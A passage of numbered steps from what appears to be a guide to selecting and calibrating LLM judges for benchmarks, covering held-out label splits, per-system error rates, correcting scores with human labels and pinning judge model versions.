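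4. Choose the prompt, format and reasoning setting on one part of the labelled sample, then compare the judges on the rest, so that the choice doesn't inflate the winner's score.

5. Calculate each judge's two error rates separately for each system, or its average preference for each system if the verdicts are pairwise. Reject a judge whose errors differ between systems by enough to change the intended conclusion. Among the judges that remain, choose the cheapest, counting any extra comparisons that a noisier judge would need.

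6. Use human labels to correct the final scores and to calculate their uncertainty. Labels that played no part in choosing the judge are best for this. If the conclusion depends on a gap smaller than that uncertainty, collect more labels or report a tie.

7. Fix the exact model version, and publish it with the prompt, the reasoning setting, the output limit and the verdicts. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so a familiar name may refer to a different judge a few months later. Run the judge on the labelled sample again at regular intervals, and add labels when a new kind of system enters the benchmark. If the provider retires the model, have the replacement score the old systems' saved answers too, so that all the systems on the leaderboard have the same judge.
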